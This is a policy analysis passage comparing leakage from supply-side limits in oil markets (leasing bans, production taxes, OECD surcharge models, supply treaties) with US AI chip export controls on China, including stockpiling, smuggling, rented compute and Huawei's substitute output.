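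Forecasts that ignored this were badly wrong. A report the Wyoming Energy Authority released in December 2020 predicted that a leasing ban would cut drilling on federal land by 62 percent in the first year. Zachary objected that even a company in a hurry needs at least 14.5 months to go from a lease to a producing well. Later events support Prest's slower timetable. The Biden administration leased between 75,000 and 249,000 acres a year in 2021-23, about a tenth of what the Trump administration had leased, and drilling on federal land stayed high. Any loss of output should come later. Kathleen Sgamma, who ran a trade group for western oil producers, said in 2024 that she expected the biggest effect in the "out years".

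The exemption also removed most of the reason to drill early, since holders of old leases had nothing to lose from a ban on new ones. Companies rushed for permits because they feared a ban on permits, which would have applied to old leases too. Such a ban would have cut emissions more, and much sooner, but Prest expected leaseholders to argue in court that their leases gave them a right to drill. The government could instead buy back the leases, and he thought some owners might sell cheaply because oil prices were low when he wrote. But buyouts can be slow. Officials had already spent decades trying to buy out oil companies with leases near Glacier National Park in Montana.

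## Taxes on oil production: how much of a cut do other countries replace?

Biden's ban on federal drilling permits never came, so nobody saw how much of the lost oil Texas or Saudi Arabia would have supplied. But governments have changed taxes on oil producers often enough for economists to learn how companies react. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) examined 84 such changes between 2000 and 2019, then estimated how much more oil other countries would supply if one group of countries raised its taxes.

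Production taxes take a share of the revenue from every barrel and let companies deduct no costs. A production tax can therefore make an expensive field unprofitable, which a tax on profits, at least in theory, cannot do. This makes it a mild limit on supply, although most governments charge it only to raise money. More than sixty countries charge one, at an average rate of 21 percent when weighted by output. On a $65 barrel that comes to $13.65, or about $32 for each ton of carbon dioxide the oil releases when burned. Carbon prices on the use of fossil fuels averaged only $3.10 a ton worldwide in early 2022, counting the many emissions that had no price.

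### What companies did when taxes changed

The records come from the consultancy Rystad Energy and cover 84 countries that produce 98 percent of the world's oil. Governments raised the tax in 54 cases and lowered it in 30, usually by about five percentage points.

Suppose a company explores in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the company then cuts exploration there but not in the other country, the tax is the likely cause, because a fall in the oil price or trouble at headquarters would affect both. Ahlvik and colleagues made this comparison across all the companies and adjusted for events that affected a whole continent. Most of the companies are small and work in a single country, so the researchers pooled them into groups and treated each group as one company.

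A government might raise its tax because its oil industry is booming, which would distort the estimates. But before the reforms, exploration followed similar trends in the countries that later changed their taxes and elsewhere. The estimates were also similar for small companies and for newcomers without existing production, which have the least influence over tax law.

Exploration spending fell by 2.6 percent for each percentage point of tax. The drop was 2.2 percent in the first five years and 4.1 percent after that, because companies need years to get from a licence to a drilled well. Discoveries fell by about 4.3 percent per point. Output from existing conventional fields did not change, because the flow from a finished well depends mostly on pressure underground. Output from unconventional deposits, such as shale and oil sands, fell by about 6 percent per point, but that estimate is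 based on only 863 observations, compared with more than 21,000 for conventional fields.

The records can also be used to look for the green paradox. A company that knows a tax rise is coming has a reason to pump more beforehand, but Ahlvik and colleagues saw no sign of this in the years just before a change. However, they dated each reform by when the tax changed, not when the government announced it. Companies that got only a few months' notice had little time to increase production, so the result is better evidence about ordinary tax changes than about a limit announced ten years ahead.

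Companies also did not appear to move their exploration abroad. When taxes rose in the other countries where a company worked, its exploration at home stayed about the same. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large shift but not a small one, and for the smallest companies it is too imprecise to be very informative. Moving exploration between countries is harder than moving rigs from New Mexico to Texas, a shift the Dallas economists expected.

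This does not rule out leakage through the world oil price, because comparing countries in the same year filters out changes in that price.

### A 20-point surcharge, with and without the rest of the world

To estimate leakage through the price, Ahlvik and colleagues built a model of the oil market from the 26,740 fields in their data. Each year, companies open the fields that cost less than the after-tax price, and explore more when that price is higher. The price starts at $65 and moves until supply equals demand. The demand curve never shifts, so the model assumes no new policies to reduce oil use.

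In one simulation, every country raises its production tax by 20 percentage points in 2020 and keeps it at that level. In the other, only members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) do so. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, including the United States, Canada, Mexico, Norway and Britain, that produces 30 percent of the world's oil.

| | Every country | OECD only |
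|---|---|---|
| Rise in the oil price, first five years | $8 to $14 | $7 to $11 |
| Rise in the oil price by 2100 | $23 to $27 | $14 to $16 |
| Leakage, first five years | None | 16 to 37% |
| Leakage in 2050 | None | 41 to 70% |
| Leakage in 2100 | None | 58 to 82% |
| Leakage over the whole period | None | 47 to 73% |
| Fall in emissions, 2020 to 2100 (billion tons of carbon dioxide) | 85 to 161 | 54 to 107 |

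The low end of each leakage range is based on an assumed demand elasticity of 0.5, and the high end on 0.2.

Leakage starts low because only unconventional output can respond quickly, and OECD countries have most of it. Leakage then rises over the following decades as the higher price leads other producers to explore more, find more oil and open fields that were not worth opening at $65.

Solving the leakage formula for outsiders' supply elasticity shows how much this matters. If outsiders hold 70 percent of the market, leakage of 16 to 37 percent in the first years implies an elasticity of about 0.15, and leakage of 58 to 82 percent by 2100 implies an elasticity of 1 or more. The formula is only approximate for a change this large, but it shows that outsiders become roughly seven times as responsive to the price.

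The model holds demand elasticity, or how strongly buyers respond to price, fixed for 80 years. Ahlvik and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since people with decades to adjust can buy different cars or heat their homes with something else. If the elasticity reached 1 by 2100, the same supply response would give leakage of 40 to 50 percent. Some of the growth in leakage is therefore real, because finding oil takes time, and some comes from the fixed elasticity.

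Other assumptions push the estimate in both directions:

- Companies may have expected some of the historical tax changes to be temporary. A permanent tax would then change exploration more than the data suggest, and outsiders would also respond more strongly to a permanently higher price, so leakage would be higher.
- The model does not let cheap oil run out. If it did, outsiders would find it harder to expand and leakage would be lower.
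- Producers in the model take the price as given, whereas OPEC may choose its output strategically.
- New discoveries outside the OECD contain the same small share of unconventional oil as before. If that share grew, outsiders could respond faster.

The estimate also covers oil alone and leaves out natural gas, as well as the emissions from extracting and refining oil.

The OECD surcharge achieves about two thirds of the cut that a worldwide surcharge would, although OECD countries produce less than a third of the world's oil. One reason is that they account for 49 percent of exploration spending. Another is that a higher oil price offsets part of the tax for the producers who pay it, and the price rises less when only the OECD acts. OECD producers therefore cut back further than they would under a worldwide surcharge. By 2100 they produce 9.0 to 9.4 billion fewer barrels a year than without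 the surcharge. They produced only about 10 billion barrels in 2019, so the estimates for late in the century depend heavily on how much new oil these countries find in the model, and the estimates for the first few decades are more reliable.

### Two other estimates

Prest and colleagues used a simpler method to estimate leakage for a single oil field anywhere in the world. They collected 21 published estimates of the demand elasticity for crude oil, which average 0.33, and nine of the supply elasticity, which average 0.42. They then drew one of each at random 10,000 times and put each pair into the leakage formula. The average leakage was 57 percent.

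They combined this with data on emissions from 586 oil and gas fields, which supply about two thirds of the world's oil and gas. An average barrel causes 520 kilograms of emissions, from the well to the exhaust pipe. Leaving it in the ground reduces world emissions by 220 kilograms, because other producers replace more than half of it. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes 650 kilograms, and leaving it in the ground reduces emissions by 350. World emissions fell in almost 99 percent of the 1.53 million simulations, which covered many combinations of lost and replacement oil. Emissions rose only when leakage was very high and dirty oil replaced clean oil. But the simulations only reflect uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between published estimates. There are only nine estimates of supply, and some come from models rather than data.

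*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) examines how Norway should cut world emissions if it acts alone. Norway produces about 2 percent of the world's oil and burns less than 0.3 percent. The model sets both the demand elasticity and the supply elasticity of non-OPEC producers at 0.5, and assumes that OPEC chooses its most profitable output. In the model, other producers replace 55 percent of any cut in Norwegian oil production.

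| | Ahlvik and colleagues | Prest and colleagues | Fæhn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cuts output | OECD countries | One oil field | Norway |
| Supply elasticity of others | About 0.15 at first, 1 or more by 2100 (implied) | 0.42 on average | 0.5 outside OPEC |
| Demand elasticity | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.33 on average | 0.5 |
| Leakage in the oil market | 47 to 73% from 2020 to 2100 | 57% | 55% |

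The agreement around 55 to 60 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because these studies share the same theory and draw on overlapping research about demand. They do show that total leakage requires extreme assumptions, such as OPEC defending a fixed oil price. OPEC would then have to replace every missing barrel, and a small country's cut would achieve nothing. If OPEC instead behaves like any other competitor, leakage in the Norwegian model falls only to 51 percent.

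The studies disagree about how much people switch from oil to other fuels. Fæhn and colleagues assume that some buyers switch to coal and gas when the oil price rises, which cancels another 9 percent of the cut. After a small adjustment for emissions during extraction, each ton of carbon dioxide that Norway leaves in the ground lowers world emissions by only 0.35 tons. Prest and colleagues treat switching as close to zero, because transport uses most of the oil and has had few alternatives. Electric cars could provide one, but they would also make buyers more responsive to the oil price, and they cause much lower emissions than petrol cars even on today's electricity.

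A policy with a high leakage rate can still be a good choice. In the Norwegian model, a ton saved by burning less oil at home lowers world emissions by 0.68 tons, almost twice as much as a ton left in the ground. Yet Fæhn and colleagues found that the cheapest way to cut world emissions by 5 million tons was to get two thirds of the reduction from lower extraction. The last barrels from Norway's ageing fields earned very little, and a few lost money, while persuading Norwegians to drive less was expensive. Cutting only consumption would have more than doubled the cost. The cost figures come from nine fields in 2009-11, so the exact split would be different now, but the reasoning applies to any country with old, barely profitable wells.

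### Cutting production and consumption together

Governments rarely count the leakage from demand-side policies. Prest points out that official studies of federal drilling discuss replacement at length, while studies of fuel economy standards typically ignore the extra oil that other countries burn when the price falls.

The table shows how the two kinds of leakage are related in a hypothetical world market of 100 million barrels a day, using the average elasticities above (0.42 for supply and 0.33 for demand). The coalition is small, so nearly all producers and consumers are outside it. Changes are in millions of barrels a day.

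| What the coalition does | Oil price | Others produce | Others burn | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 1 million less | +1.3% | +0.56 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Burns 1 million less | −1.3% | −0.56 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
| Does both | No change | No change | No change | −1.00 |

When the coalition does both, the world burns a million barrels less, exactly as much as the coalition gave up.

Prest describes the two policies as partners that remove each other's weaknesses. That is true of the price, but combining them saves no extra oil. In the table, the policies save 0.44 and 0.56 million barrels separately and 1 million together, so the coalition makes two cuts of a million barrels each to save one million.

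Matching a cut in production with an equal cut in consumption makes the saving certain, even if the leakage estimates in this section are wrong. If the demand elasticity were 0.1 instead of 0.33, a cut in production alone would save about 0.19 million barrels, but the matched cuts would still save one million. Drivers also avoid a jump in the petrol price, which should make the policy easier to keep.

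Few countries can do this alone. Norway produces far more oil than it burns, and Japan burns far more than it produces, so a balanced coalition needs both kinds of country. National emissions accounts are another obstacle because they count reductions in the oil a country burns but not in the oil it extracts. A government that closes an oil field therefore gets no credit towards its climate target for the oil that customers abroad no longer burn.

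### Buying the deposits that would replace the cut

Bård Harstad's 2012 proposal, which Holtsmark cites, is to prevent leakage by buying foreign deposits. Suppose the oil price is $65 a barrel and a coalition's cut would push it to $68. The only new deposits outsiders would open are those that cost between $65 and $68 a barrel to extract. If the coalition buys those deposits first and leaves them closed, the price can rise by $3 without adding any foreign supply. In the leakage formula, the outsiders' supply elasticity is zero over that price range, so leakage is also zero.

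The deposits should be cheap, since they earn nothing when oil sells for $65 a barrel and at most $3 a barrel when it sells for $68. Buying Saudi Arabia's best fields would be very expensive and is unnecessary, because the Saudis will pump that oil at either price.

Fæhn and colleagues call the result promising but expect asymmetric information, incomplete contracts and failed bargaining to make such deals difficult. An owner knows the cost of a deposit better than the buyer does and will exaggerate its value. A contract cannot easily stop a later government from taking the deposit back and drilling. Most of the long-run leakage in the OECD simulation comes from oil that nobody has found yet, so the coalition would have to buy exploration rights over large areas as well as known deposits. It would also have to buy much more than in this example, because the simulated price rises by $14 to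 $16 rather than $3.

### A treaty that some producers refuse to join

In *The Case for a Supply-Side Climate Treaty*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Geir Asheim and colleagues propose a broader plan, an agreement among producers to limit extraction. They argue that it would strengthen the Paris Agreement even if some countries stayed out. Limiting extraction would raise the oil price, so people in countries outside the agreement would burn less too, whereas a cut in consumption lowers the price and leads them to burn more.

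The OECD simulation gives some support to this view, since the coalition achieves two thirds of the worldwide effect with most producers outside it. Governments may have a reason to join because they would collect more tax, though their oil companies and all consumers would lose. But producers and governments outside the coalition gain from the higher price without giving anything up, so each country would rather have the others sign. Ahlvik and colleagues say the stability of such a coalition still needs research.

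A surcharge in the OECD alone also costs more per ton of carbon dioxide prevented, because it misses cheap opportunities to cut output elsewhere. The worldwide surcharge breaks even if preventing a ton is worth $72 to $84, and the OECD surcharge breaks even at $88 to $124.

The existing coalition, the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, is much smaller than the OECD. Denmark and Costa Rica launched it in 2021, and its core members promise to stop issuing new licences and eventually end extraction. Costa Rica has no oil industry and Denmark has a small one. The United States, Canada, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Net-Zero Producers Forum, founded the same year, which aims to reduce emissions from producing oil and gas but does not limit how much its members produce. Because the alliance has such a small share of the market, its leakage rate should be close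 to the rate for a single oil field.

### Why a supply limit can slow outsiders down

The price rise that causes leakage can also counter the green paradox. If an announced carbon tax will lower next year's price by $5, an owner sells now. A production limit that will raise next year's price by $5 removes that incentive, and by itself would make the owner wait.

Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, show in a theoretical model that when a coalition credibly announces future supply limits, emissions in the rest of the world are delayed. But owners who will lose the right to drill still have a reason to hurry, as the rush for federal permits in 2020 showed. Hagem and Storrøsten also find that the coalition should shift its carbon tax from consumers toward producers over time if the discounted damage from a ton of carbon falls.

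The two objections to supply limits weaken each other. In the simplest green paradox model, outsiders eventually sell all their oil anyway, so a higher price cannot increase the total they sell. If a coalition leaves a billion barrels in the ground for good, the world burns a billion barrels less, and long-run leakage is zero. Prest and colleagues point this out, although they think the model fits the evidence badly. Leakage is large only if a higher price leads outsiders to find and open more oil. But then a lower price must lead them to leave some of it in the ground, which weakens the green paradox in Gerlagh's and Kellogg's models. A critic cannot consistently claim, about the same oil, that owners will sell all of it regardless of price and that a higher price will increase the total they sell.

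All of this depends on outsiders believing that the limit will last. Ahlvik and colleagues note that if producers outside the OECD expected the surcharge to end after some years, they might pump faster while the price was high and have less oil to sell later. Leakage would then be higher than in the simulation at first and lower later. Governments have repealed enough restrictions on fossil fuel production that an owner could reasonably expect a repeal.

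## US chip export controls on China: buying ahead and finding substitutes

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending a product abroad. The US government has changed its controls on AI chips about every six months on average since October 2022, and Chinese technology companies have had to guess whether they could keep buying American chips, much as an oil company has to guess whether a production tax will last. These controls are the closest case in AI to a supply limit where we can measure how buyers behaved. Buyers' orders and estimates of China's compute give some idea of whether they hurried to buy and how much of the lost supply they replaced.

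But the controls only restrict who may have a chip, not how many chips factories make or what anyone trains on them, and a chip that cannot go to China usually goes to a buyer elsewhere. The case is therefore evidence about how buyers act when they fear losing an input, but not about whether a developer that expects a cap on its own training would start a large run early.

### The rules and the warning they gave

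The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, responded by designing slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, which fell outside the limits. A year later BIS issued new rules that covered those chips too. BIS describes the 2023 rules as reinforcing the earlier ones, which aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rules covered whole servers and future chips above the thresholds, and applied to sales in other countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Nvidia then designed a still weaker chip for China, the H20.

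| Date | Change | Time between announcement and effect |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Licences for the A800, H800 and similar chips | 30 days, then cut to 6 |
| 2 December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory, and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment | None, though companies had until 31 December to comply for some items |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for advanced chips worldwide | Several months, but BIS dropped the rule in May |
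| 9 April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction | A loosening |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the H200, a stronger chip | A loosening |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent many chips to Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five more countries | 4 days, with longer for some existing business |

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. Without enough of it, the processor is idle much of the time.

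### Orders placed ahead of a rule

In autumn 2023, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had orders with Nvidia worth more than $5 billion for delivery in 2024. Nvidia tried to deliver some of those chips before new export rules were due to take effect in mid-November, according to *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. The government stopped this on 23 October by telling Nvidia that the rules applied immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Because the companies had ordered the chips for the following year, only the six-day attempt to bring deliveries forward was a response to the deadline, not the full $5 billion in orders.

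Chinese companies were much more successful at stockpiling memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks compute, estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the December controls took hold. Huawei, the electronics company that makes China's leading AI chips, probably got most of it. If Huawei got four fifths, as Epoch AI assumes, put eight stacks in each chip and lost a fifth of the chips in assembly, it had enough memory for about a million chips. Epoch AI estimates that the whole stockpile was enough for one to two million. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, so the memory would cover at least a year of production at that rate. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The stockpile therefore delayed the effect of the controls but did not prevent it, much as a stock of drilling permits would have done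 for the largest oil companies in New Mexico.

The best-known rush was for the H20, in early 2025. The reports disagree about its size.

| | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the first three months of 2025 | At least $16 billion | The Information |
| Rush orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, about a million chips | Over $12 billion | Nikkei Asia |
| H20s sold from 27 January until the licence requirement | $4.6 billion | Nvidia |
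| H20s that Nvidia could not ship in the rest of that quarter | $2.5 billion | Nvidia |

The Information and Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* both relied on unnamed people who knew about the orders. The sales figures come from Nvidia (2025), which had to report them to investors. By these figures, deliveries were only about 30 to 40 percent of the reported orders. Nvidia's figure leaves out the first weeks of January, so the share would be slightly higher if it shipped many H20s then.

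The H20 is also a weak chip, so the stockpile held less computing power than its price suggests. Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (on sale since 2022) that could do the same amount of calculation. Epoch AI estimates that China imported a total of almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s. At that ratio, the $4.6 billion of chips sold in early 2025 equals about 56,000 H100s, and the full $16 billion order would have equalled about 200,000. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even the full order would have been about 1 percent of the total. This measure somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because the chip is better at inference, the work of running a finished model, than its raw speed suggests.

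### Fear of a ban or demand for DeepSeek?

Chinese companies had another reason to buy chips in early 2025, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released R1. The model outperformed many leading American ones, and companies across China rushed to offer it to their customers. Tencent began adding DeepSeek's technology to WeChat, its messaging app, in February. *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) cites Reuters sources who said the surge in H20 orders came mainly from this demand, not from fear of new rules.

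The executives who spoke to Nikkei Asia two months later gave a different account. One said that the H20 restriction "was widely anticipated across the industry" and that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling. The three big buyers had started preparing for a ban in 2024, before R1 came out. They asked for roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. A company with more customers needs more chips, but it has little reason to want a year's worth at once unless it doubts it can buy more later.

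That argument is good but not conclusive. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, so "a year's supply" may have meant a year at the 2024 pace, and the DeepSeek boom could have used it up much sooner. Executives who had just lost access to the chip also had a reason to tell suppliers and reporters that they were well prepared.

Nvidia's sales give an upper limit on the combined effect of demand and the fear of losing access to the chip. Without the licence requirement, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter, against an average of about $3 billion a quarter in 2024. The increase is about $4 billion, or less if sales were already rising late in 2024, which is likely because the chip only went on sale that year. There is no good way to divide the increase between the two causes. In New Mexico, permits on state and private land could be compared with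 the federal permits that companies feared losing. A similar comparison here would need a chip that Chinese companies wanted just as much but did not expect to lose, and no such chip was available in large numbers.

### Why governments stopped giving notice

In October 2023, BIS cut short the 30-day notice when Nvidia started to use it. BIS learned from this and has rarely given notice since. The December 2024 rules on memory and equipment took effect three days before the government formally published them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The H20 requirement, which Nvidia found out about on 9 April 2025, applied to that quarter's remaining shipments.

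Withholding formal notice worked for the H20, in that most of the reported orders went undelivered. It did not work for memory, because buyers had anticipated the rule and stockpiled before it existed. An announcement effect starts when people begin to expect a rule, which can happen without formal notice. After BIS restricted the H100 and then the H800, Chinese buyers had reason to suspect that the H20 would be next, even without an announcement.

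Sudden rules also have drawbacks. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it had made or promised to buy and could no longer sell. Companies also can't point out mistakes before the rules take effect. The public can comment on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule sets a 90-day deadline for data centres that give Chinese companies "significant" computing power, without clearly defining the word.

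That rule handles rushed buying more carefully than the earlier ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that shipments already on their way get 30 days to arrive, which protects sellers who acted before the rule. New orders get no grace period, so buyers gain nothing by ordering quickly. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Their customers can use the chips heavily in the meantime, but they cannot stockpile computing time as they could chips or memory.

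BIS has also claimed that some of this renting was already illegal, because a 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China covered chips in other countries that a Chinese company used remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive rule. The criticism is partly persuasive, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access. If courts accept the claim, companies will have to expect that BIS may restrict something without notice by reinterpreting an old rule.

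### A rule with a long notice period

The AI Diffusion Rule should have been a better test of whether buyers rush to purchase before a limit takes effect. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers and limited the chips that buyers in many of them could import, and companies had several months before they had to comply. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and BIS withdrew most of it in November 2026. A data centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf therefore had about four months to buy ahead of a published limit.

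It is unclear whether anyone bought ahead of the rule. The reports of stockpiling in early 2025 are about Chinese companies preparing for an expected ban on the H20, a separate matter. Chip imports into South-East Asia were growing quickly, but they had been growing before the rule because data centres there rented chips to Chinese customers, so the totals are not enough to identify a rush.

There are also reasons to expect only a little buying ahead. Buyers could doubt that a new president would keep the rule. The rule also exempted small orders, and by WilmerHale's comparison the exemption covered at least 1,500 H100s, more than twice the amount that triggers the 2026 rule. Nvidia was already selling every top chip it could make, so a buyer in a hurry could move up the queue but could not increase production. An oil field's owner, by contrast, controls the supply and can pump faster.

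### Beijing's own limit

Chinese companies also have to guess what their own government will do. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, and BIS set out the conditions in January. They include a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number Nvidia sells to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Beijing had not decided whether to let the chips in, and that month it reportedly asked some companies to halt their orders, partly to keep them from stockpiling in the meantime (RTÉ, *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*). The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government did not confirm it.

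Beijing thus responded to the rush to buy as Washington had, by ending the buying period early. It went further in one respect, because it stopped the orders before there was any rule for buyers to get ahead of.

Beijing's own limits were also large. By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several of the biggest Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong together matched about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year. On 17 November, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped these shipments. Any estimate of the effect of American controls on China in 2026 has to account for chips that Washington approved but Beijing did not let in.

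### How much Huawei can replace

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are several times as powerful, so in H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 and 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

Memory holds Huawei back most. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for this year's chips comes from:

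| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory from the 2024 stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's chips depend on foreign memory that the controls were supposed to keep out, and half use memory that makes them less useful for much AI work. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

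The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its assumptions favour Huawei. It assumes Huawei will make two million chips in 2026, half a million more than Epoch AI assumes, yet its estimate of Huawei's share for that year is about the same as Epoch AI's.

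The market research firm TrendForce projected a much higher figure, with domestic suppliers taking about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Both figures can be right, because Chinese companies can buy few American chips, so Huawei can lead a small market. Market share is therefore a poor measure of how much of the lost compute Huawei has replaced.

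To estimate how much of the lost supply Huawei replaces, we have to guess what China would have bought without controls. China accounted for nearly 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024. If it had bought 17 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have received about 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 would replace at most 23 percent of that, because Huawei would have sold some chips anyway. If the United States and its allies instead limited the total number of chips they made for all buyers, Huawei's current output would replace only a few percent of any large cut.

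### Smuggled and rented chips

Leakage in the oil market comes from other producers, while much of the leakage in the chip market comes from the restricted producers' own chips reaching Chinese companies despite the controls.

Some chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. That figure combines an estimate of about 530,000, based on court cases and press investigations of missing chips, with one of about 700,000, based on reports about the people who sell banned chips inside China. The true figure could plausibly be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate partly based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

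Trade records suggest that smuggling is substantial. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024-25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Such records can also differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much.

Smuggling also grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips totaled about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the growth to the stricter controls. The number of chips rose by only about two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the rest of the increase in computing power came from newer and more powerful chips.

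Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips despite their fairly small economies, largely to serve Chinese customers. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, by the calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also requires licences for chips sent to those four countries and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Data centres that only run recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in online shops, are exempt.

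ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the world's. Combining this estimate with Epoch AI's figures gives a rough breakdown.

| Source of China's compute | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.7 |
| Rented chips (the remainder) | 0.9 |
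| Total | 2.8 |

The figure for renting is the least reliable, because it comes from subtracting one group's estimates from another's, and ChinaTalk's range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

These numbers allow a crude estimate of leakage. Suppose that without the controls, Chinese companies would have had 17 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 million. Legal imports and Chinese chips supply 1.2 million, so they lost 2.2 million, and smuggling and renting replaced about 1.6 million of that, or 73 percent. If they would have had a quarter of the world's compute, the loss is 3.8 million and leakage is 42 percent. The 57 percent that Prest and colleagues found for oil falls between these two estimates, but the uncertainty is much greater here. Under the 17 percent assumption, leakage is only 27 percent at the low end of ChinaTalk's range and exceeds 100 percent at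 the high end. The calculation also overstates leakage because some companies would have rented chips abroad without any controls, and understates it because it counts Huawei's chips as if China would have had them anyway.

### What the controls still cost

Even with high leakage, Chinese developers work with much less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share has been falling.

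The compute that Chinese companies do get is expensive. Smuggled chips sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. At the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's best chip does less than a third as much calculation per dollar as Nvidia's B300. It has about as much memory speed per dollar, though, so the gap is smaller for work that depends more on memory speed. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking hundreds of them together, and its 384-chip system uses nearly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's comparable one.

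Training on Huawei's chips has been harder than running models on them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. If the finding is right, those models depended on smuggled or rented chips, and strict enforcement would have hindered their developers more than the controls have so far.

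The effect of the November 2026 rule is not yet known. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that it "sets everyone back in China", although an executive who wants looser rules has reason to stress the damage. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre sales next year because of the new rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 for a B300, even the lower figure would buy roughly a million chips, each about seven times as powerful as Huawei's best. The forecast overstates what Chinese companies will lose, because it covers all the buyers that the rules affect and some of the money would have paid for networking equipment.

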